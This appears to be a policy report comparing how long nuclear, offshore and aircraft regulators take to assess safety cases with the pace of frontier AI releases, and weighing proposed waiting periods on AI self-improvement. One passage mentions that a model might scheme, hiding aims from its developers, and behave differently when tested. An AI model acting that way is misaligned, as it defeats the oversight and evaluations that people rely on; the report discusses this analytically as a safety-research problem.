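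This work still has to be done during construction. At Hinkley Point C, ONR reviewed progress on the findings before it agreed to the main installation of mechanical, electrical and ventilation equipment in the first unit. When ONR finished assessing the UK EPR, it had set 17 points during construction by which the operator must resolve particular findings. The operator's own schedule had only four such points, and ONR now lets the operator propose the dates.

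### Agreeing the scope early

Agreeing on scope early keeps the applicant from writing the wrong documents and the regulator from having to ask for the right ones later. Rolls-Royce SMR submitted its Step 2 documents to an agreed schedule and froze its design in December 2023, eight months into the step. The Office for Nuclear Regulation sent the company 208 queries and two observations. The step took 16 months, as planned.

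A narrow scope removes little scrutiny from the topics that both sides include, but it can postpone scrutiny of the rest. This can shorten the first assessment but lengthen the project. GE Vernova Hitachi left much of the evidence on British requirements for a later project, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation warned that by then the design might be too mature to make safer without significant cost and delay.

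### Reusing findings and assessing only the change

When ONR found gaps in the BWRX-300's safety case, GE Vernova Hitachi could sometimes point to work already under way for the Canadian regulator. This gave ONR confidence that the gap in evidence on break exclusion zones, for example, wasn't a fundamental shortfall, so ONR could reach its Step 2 judgement without waiting for the company to finish the same work for Britain.

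A regulator that reuses another's assessment avoids repeating the analysis, but it may also miss any error the first regulator missed. ONR reduces this risk by sampling the evidence behind important foreign findings. European train operators want to save time in a similar way, by having authorities rely on the independent bodies' certificates.

Regulators save time when they assess only what has changed. Australian law gives the regulator 60 fewer days to assess a revised offshore safety case than a new one. Once ONR has approved a reactor design, later applicants are spared a full reassessment, although ONR may reopen a topic if the site differs from what the designers assumed, the design changes or new information appears.

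The regulator then looks less closely at the unchanged parts, which may contain unnoticed faults. It may also miss how a new part affects an old one. Saving time this way is safest where the earlier assessment was thorough and the applicant can show exactly what the change affects.

### Deadlines and more staff

A legal deadline gives a regulator a reason to start promptly and deal with disagreements among its staff. The evidence is mixed on whether deadlines shorten the whole process. NOPSEMA met all its legal limits in 2025 while leaving some assessments open, and much of the NRC's progress on the Kemmerer plant came before the order for an 18-month limit.

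The UK ABWR assessment shows how a deadline could reduce scrutiny. If the regulators had given themselves 18 months from April 2014 to settle the source terms, they would have had to decide in October 2015, when Hitachi-GE was still more than a year from an adequate answer. They could have rejected the design, extended the deadline or accepted weaker evidence. A deadline saves time without reducing scrutiny only if the regulator is free to reject the design or extend the deadline.

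A regulator can hire more inspectors without reducing scrutiny. ONR enlarged its team as the UK HPR1000 assessment became more detailed, and had more than 40 specialist inspectors by the last step. The applicant pays for the inspectors, and Hitachi-GE's bill for ONR's work on the UK ABWR was about £34 million.

But more inspectors can shorten only the regulator's part of the work. The regulators waited more than eight months for Hitachi-GE's first full answer on source terms, and extra staff at ONR would not have brought it sooner. Extra staff would help most where the regulator has complete documents but no one free to read them.

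### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do some certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA says it has never let companies certify their own aircraft, because it oversees these employees and takes part directly when a design has new features. It has delegated work since the 1920s, and Congress has passed several laws directing it to delegate more.

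Having manufacturers' engineers check designs reduces the work for the FAA's own staff. The agency's certification service has just over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to cover nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. Manufacturers' engineers also know their own designs better than an outsider would. The disadvantage is that they work for the company that wants the design approved.

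The 737 MAX was the main test of this system. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and automatically pushed the nose down if the sensor showed that the angle of attack was too high. On 29 October 2018 a false reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots lost control, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

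Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know this. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. The FAA had left much of the checking of the system to Boeing's authorised staff. In 2020, after an investigation, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions, its concealment of information and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

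Delegation was only part of the problem, because an inspector who doesn't know what a system can do may miss a danger whether they work for the regulator or the manufacturer. The FAA's own engineers and test pilots took part in flight tests of MCAS, and the agency still approved it. But delegation made it easier for important information to stay inside Boeing, and it exposed the people doing the checks to pressure from their employer.

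Nobody knows how much time delegation saved on the 737 MAX. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. If closer checking had doubled the 13 months between first flight and certification, the added delay would still have been shorter than the grounding.

Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about their designs. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and it must review assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates work on certain critical features.

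The Act also required an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The 24-member review panel worked for a year and made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA in February 2024. Under a 2022 policy, companies must investigate any allegation that managers have interfered with employees doing FAA work, and report the results to the FAA. Those employees can also speak to FAA officials directly.

The reform has probably lengthened some certifications, including the 737-7's, though the redesign of the anti-ice system accounts for part of that delay.

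### The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce

In 2025 the British government asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a review of civil and military nuclear regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) concluded that the system was failing and had helped make Britain the most expensive country to build nuclear projects in. Fingleton argued that regulation punishes failure without rewarding success, puts procedure before results and gives nobody enough reason to keep costs down.

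Fingleton blamed the regulators, but also slow decisions by ministers' departments, badly designed laws, and companies with too little incentive to challenge costly demands. As many as six regulators can oversee a single defence project, with none in charge. He found that regulators' own decisions were often more cautious than the risk justified.

Fingleton's 47 recommendations included a new commission to make final decisions on major nuclear questions, with ONR acting as lead regulator in the meantime. The government, not each regulator, would define how much risk is tolerable. He also wanted safety cases to go back to being working documents for the companies that run nuclear sites, instead of paperwork for regulatory approval.

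The Fingleton review is weaker as evidence of how much time regulation wastes. Its main text doesn't directly cite the consultation responses or the evidence behind the case studies, partly to protect people who spoke openly, so readers can't easily check them. Many of its proposals also concern planning and environmental law and would not shorten the assessment of a safety case.

The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. Its implementation plan followed three months after the review, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the lead regulator arrangement was to begin immediately and the other reforms were to be finished by the end of 2027. Some of these reforms need new laws, so that date may slip.

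The industry was enthusiastic, and Tom Greatrex, chief executive of the Nuclear Industry Association, said in *NIA response to Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce final report* that the changes would make projects faster and cheaper. Wildlife charities objected to the proposal that developers could pay into a nature fund instead of studying and reducing the harm at each site. The nuclear regulators' own plans of May 2026 are also meant to speed up assessment, but they keep ONR responsible for the decision.

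### Whether faster assessment weakens safety

Fingleton wrote that there was "no intent to weaken nuclear safety" and expected safety to improve, because simpler rules would let people concentrate on the greatest risks. This is plausible where regulators repeat each other's work or argue over trivial hazards, because inspectors could spend that time on serious ones.

However, an assessment that looks slow may be finding real faults. The regulators' questions about the UK ABWR exposed a gap in analysis on which much of the safety case depended. The 95 design changes to the UK HPR1000 also came from work for its GDA. Some of those changes may have brought little benefit, but judging an assessment only by how long it took would overlook the useful ones.

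Accident records can't settle whether shorter assessments are weaker for new British reactors, because none of the four designs that have completed a full GDA has started operating in Britain. Only the UK EPR is under construction there. The 737 MAX is stronger evidence that weak scrutiny can be fatal, but it doesn't show that every shorter assessment is weaker.

The effect of a reform therefore depends largely on what it removes. Receiving a complete case at the start can save months without removing any checks. Fingleton's proposal on safety cases is harder to judge. Haddon-Cave also wanted the people who run a system to own its safety case, and a company may well write a better case if it is for its own use. But Hitachi-GE thought its first answer on source terms was ready to submit, and an outside regulator had to show that it wasn't.

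## Comparing these durations with the pace of AI model releases

Google DeepMind released four AI models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, about one every 16 days, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, a regulator that took 90 days to review each model, Australia's limit for a new offshore safety case, would have five or six under review at once. It would need more staff, but a manageable number. It is less certain that developers could supply evidence good enough for a decision in 90 days, or that every release would need a full review.

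### Which AI events resemble which approvals

Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds. The developer then adds safeguards, such as filters, and connects the model to tools. Later changes to the weights, safeguards or tools resemble changes that need different kinds of approval in the older industries.

| AI event | Closest approval | Time in the older industry |
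|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a substantially more capable model | New offshore safety case, reactor design or aircraft type | 90 days (Australian limit), 4 to 10 years, 5 to 9 years |
| A developer trains an existing model further and releases the result as a new version | Derivative aircraft | 3 to 5 years |
| A developer gives a released model new tools or safeguards | Revision of an offshore safety case | 30 days (Australian limit) |
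| A developer copies an unchanged model to another data centre | Conformity to type | 3 working days on average |

The match is closest for copies. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers file a hash of each model with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, so two copies with the same hash are almost certainly identical. An auditor could confirm this in much less than three days. The hash doesn't cover the filters around the model or the security of the data centre, which would need a separate check.

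It is harder to tell whether an AI model is a new design or a derivative. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored Gemini 4 Neon one point above the earlier Gemini 4 Carbon on its general index, at about 17% lower cost per task. Neon looks like a derivative if judged by capability alone, but the scores don't show how much of its training was new.

annawang proposes a test that doesn't depend on how the developer made the model. A family of models would need a review once any version became substantially more capable than the last model to complete one. Because the comparison is with the last reviewed model, a developer couldn't avoid review indefinitely by making many small improvements. Neon might not need a full review on this test, depending on what "substantially" means and which model had last passed.

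A regulator would also have to choose whether to review a model before its public release or before the developer's own staff use it. An offshore platform does nothing hazardous with oil until it starts operating, but an AI company may use a model for research well before customers can, and a review tied to public release would miss the risks of that earlier use. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* compared Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026, using a chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The internal models were ahead by about five points on average on the chart's capability index.

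### Release dates in autumn 2026

The interval between releases depends on whether one counts announcements or general availability. Google announced Argon, the first of its four models, on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that Google was limiting it to small groups of testers at first, with a focus on defence against cyberattacks. Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, according to a second post by Kavukcuoglu. It announced the fourth model, Neon, on 18 November and made it available to the public that day (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*).

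| Measurement | First event | Last event | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's announcements | Argon, 30 September | Neon, 18 November | 49 days for three intervals, or 16 days each |
| Google's general availability, Argon to Neon | 13 October | 18 November | 36 days |
| OpenAI's Sol models | GPT-6.1 Sol, late September | GPT-6.2 Sol, by 17 November | About 7 weeks |

The OpenAI dates are approximate and come from press and testers' reports. Sixteen days is fast even for this industry, and seven weeks is too short to show that Google will sustain that pace.

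A model can also go out of use before a regulator would have finished reviewing it. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reports that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app about five weeks after Argon arrived there. A 90-day regulatory review of Argon starting on 30 September would have been due to end on 29 December, 41 days after Neon's release. Google would presumably have planned its releases differently if it had needed approval for each.

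### One review at a time, or several

If a regulator reviews only one model from each developer at a time, the number of decisions a year for each developer is 365 divided by the days per review. If reviews can overlap, the average number of models under review is the number of releases per day multiplied by the days per review. Google made three releases in 49 days. At that pace, a 90-day review would mean an average of about 5.5 Google models under review at once (3/49 × 90).

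| Days per review | Decisions a year, one at a time | Reviews in progress, if they overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 26 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 12 | 1.8 |
| 90 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 180 | 2 | 11 |

A developer releasing models at Google's pace would make about 22 releases a year. A regulator that reviewed them one at a time, taking 90 days for each, would decide on four a year and fall 18 further behind every year. The queue would grow even if each review took 30 days. The developer would have to release fewer models or submit several together.

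If reviews overlap and the regulator has enough staff, there is no queue. Every model reaches the public 90 days later than it otherwise would, but after the first decision the developer still gets a decision about every 16 days. Assuming each review needs six people full time, the regulator would need 33 people for the 5.5 reviews under way at once, and about 100 if three developers released models at the same pace. Six is only an assumption, but ONR had more than 40 specialist inspectors on a single reactor design.

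Overlapping reviews work less well when the models have a lot in common. Suppose a developer submits a model every 16 days, all with the same safeguard, and on day 80 the regulator finds that the safeguard fails. Five reviews are open by then, and all five safety cases need correcting. Offshore regulators avoid this problem by refusing to assess two submissions for the same installation at once.

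A developer could instead submit one case for a whole family of models. If Google had submitted one such case every 49 days and each review had taken 90 days, an average of 1.8 cases would have been under review at a time. But the developer would have to know in advance roughly what the later models could do, or delay releasing the early ones until the last was ready.

### The case that safety cases are too slow

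The argument that safety cases are too slow for frontier AI (the most capable models) combines four claims: that assessment takes months or years, that developers release models every few weeks, that every release needs its own full case, and that releases can't wait. The release dates support the second claim, but the other three are more doubtful.

The longest durations, for reactors and aircraft, include much of the design work as well as the assessment. Training a model also takes time, but the developer would do that even without a regulator, so the comparable period for AI starts once the model is finished and the case is written. The closest equivalents are the 90 days for an offshore case and the 12 weeks between the 737-10's last test flight and its certificate.

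AI already has one rough example of its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted version of the risk report that Anthropic, the company Amodei heads, produced in August 2026. METR's review of the report appeared in November, and found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. The two documents are two to four months apart, about as long as an offshore assessment. METR may have needed less time than that, because Anthropic agreed only in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). But a regulator would probably take longer if it had to defend a refusal, whereas METR was not deciding whether Anthropic could release anything.

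### Missing standards and failure data

The strongest objection to using the older industries as a baseline is that their assessors know what evidence to ask for. An aircraft manufacturer works from a list of rules, and an analyst of offshore fires can use measured leak rates. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that AI has no mature science of risk assessment, and that this makes it hard to write an industry standard for safety cases. If so, an AI assessment could take longer than 90 days, given that even a standard nuclear analysis, the UK ABWR's source terms, took 31 months.

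Buhl and colleagues (2024) were more hopeful in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, arguing that developers could already write rudimentary cases based on existing safety frameworks, which are the companies' own policies for managing severe risks. But they expected cases for future systems to need significant research breakthroughs, partly because a model's inner workings are opaque and people can use it for almost anything.

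A high-assurance safety case for a very capable model would need two kinds of evidence that are especially hard to get. The developer would have to show that the model isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't hiding aims its developers would reject. Unlike a steel wall, a model might behave differently because it is being tested. The developer would also have to show that the most capable governments couldn't steal the weights, and reaching that level of security might take more than four years. A faster regulator wouldn't help with either, because the time would go into research and preparation.

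Failure data are also scarce, although common faults show up quickly because a popular model may answer more questions in five weeks than an airliner makes flights in its lifetime. Rare and disastrous faults may take longer to appear, and experience with one model is useful for the next only if the two behave alike.

Rules for AI may also go out of date faster. An American aircraft can meet rules that are up to five years old when it receives its certificate. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. Rules written for the earlier models would have missed most of the risks of the later ones.

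Westover expects the lack of standards to make safety cases too weak rather than too slow. He examines a scheme in which outside auditors judge a developer's safety case, and the developer must halt development if they aren't convinced. He expects that under commercial pressure, and without clear criteria, auditors would approve dangerous models. He also points out that blocking deployment doesn't stop someone from stealing the developer's methods.

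His objection is serious, but NOPSEMA does reject some safety cases, even though acceptance depends on judgement. However, it can rely on decades of engineering knowledge, which an AI regulator would lack.

### Whether an update can count as a revision

Most Australian offshore submissions count as revisions. If most AI releases could too, a regulator with 30 days to assess each one would have about two under review at a time for each developer that releases models as often as Google does. The regulator would need to do full reviews only for the occasional large advance.

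This depends on knowing what a change affects. Adding a compressor changes the pipework and the possible fires near it, and an engineer can explain why the cranes and lifeboats are unaffected. But further training can alter weights that a model uses for many tasks, so a developer that trains a model to write better code can't assume it will still refuse to help build a weapon.

Even changing a setting can improve some results and worsen others. Neon lets users choose how much effort the model puts into a task. Artificial Analysis found that Neon got its best overall score at the highest setting, but on one visual reasoning test it scored 28.0% at that setting and 33.4% at the one below. These scores measure performance, not safety, and some of the difference may be chance, but they still show why a regulator would want new tests after a change that looks small.

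A regulator could therefore accept old arguments about the company's security and management but ask for a full set of behavioural tests on every new version. Whether this takes 30 days or 90 would depend on how long the tests run. Buhl and colleagues wrote that research was still needed on when and how developers should update a case after deployment.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on AI safety cases for giving too little attention to the whole life of a system. Much of that work justifies safety cases by citing their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where companies start the case during design and update it during operation. An AI developer that did the same could show a regulator its main arguments before training finished. The regulator would then have less new material to read at the end, although the total work might not fall.

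### Using AI to write and check the case

AI can draft documents and look for inconsistencies much faster than people can. But, as in the compressor example, the delay may come from waiting for a test rather than from writing the case.

Testing a model may be easier to speed up than testing a wall, since a developer can run many copies at once. But annawang notes that more capable models may have problems that are hard to find in short tests, such as those that arise when many copies work together, tasks are long or a model has a memory. A test of how a model behaves over a month of continuous work could take about a month unless researchers can simulate that work faster.

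Regulators could also use AI to check safety cases, and it would help most in finding gaps and contradictions. It might have caught the many hazards left open in the Nimrod safety case. It is less dependable for checking whether a model is scheming, because the checking model may have similar faults. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that a year or two of AI-assisted safety research will show with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

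### Whether releases can wait

Developers have already held models back. Google took 13 days to move Argon from limited testing to general release. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. In the meantime, it moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

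These were voluntary decisions, and a company might not make them if a competitor were about to overtake it. A legal requirement on all developers in a country would reduce the pressure from domestic competitors, but not from foreign ones. Westover estimates that the United States leads China by several months and warns that pauses based on safety cases might last too long.

How much a review reduced that lead would depend on whether it delayed only public release or internal use as well. A 90-day review of public releases delays each model once, but the delays don't accumulate, because the developer can still use the model internally to build the next one. If the review also delays internal use, work on each generation may start later, and the lead shrinks further. But a review that covers only public releases leaves the risks of internal use unreviewed.

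### A wait of 60 to 90 days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. A model significantly more capable than its predecessors would not be allowed to help improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend this period substantially. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether but wants to prevent models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding.

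The length is similar to an offshore assessment, but the rule works differently.

| Rule or proposal | Period | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 days at first | Use in improving future frontier models |
| Anthropic's voluntary version | 14 days after training | Use in improving future models |
| annawang's proposal | 10 days after filing a hash, perhaps rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing |
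| Westover's temporary rule | 6 months after the developer makes the model | Use in AI research |
| Australian limit for a new offshore case | 90 days after submission for the regulator to respond | Operation, until the regulator accepts the case |

NOPSEMA's 90 days are a limit on the regulator, whereas Amodei's 60 to 90 days are a minimum delay for the developer. That delay ends on a known date whether or not anyone has finished assessing the model, so developers can plan for it and there is little to dispute. Westover prefers fixed waits for now because they don't require anyone to judge a safety case. But a fixed wait can end before testers have understood a problem.

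Amodei also wants laws requiring a risk assessment each time a company begins training a frontier model or using it internally. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. If a regulator used the waiting period to read the risk assessment, it would have about as long as NOPSEMA has for a new offshore case, or up to 30 days less.

Anthropic's wait of 14 days is much shorter. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator takes until day 15 just to decide whether a case is worth assessing in detail. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and says the company may extend the wait.

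Forecasters expect even the longer wait to have a modest effect. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. For the 14-day wait, he estimates delays of about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Gould and Bostock (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026) calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly weaker than the one being held back.

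Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland describes his own as highly uncertain. They still suggest that delaying one step can delay the whole process by a very different amount, as in preparing a safety case. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.
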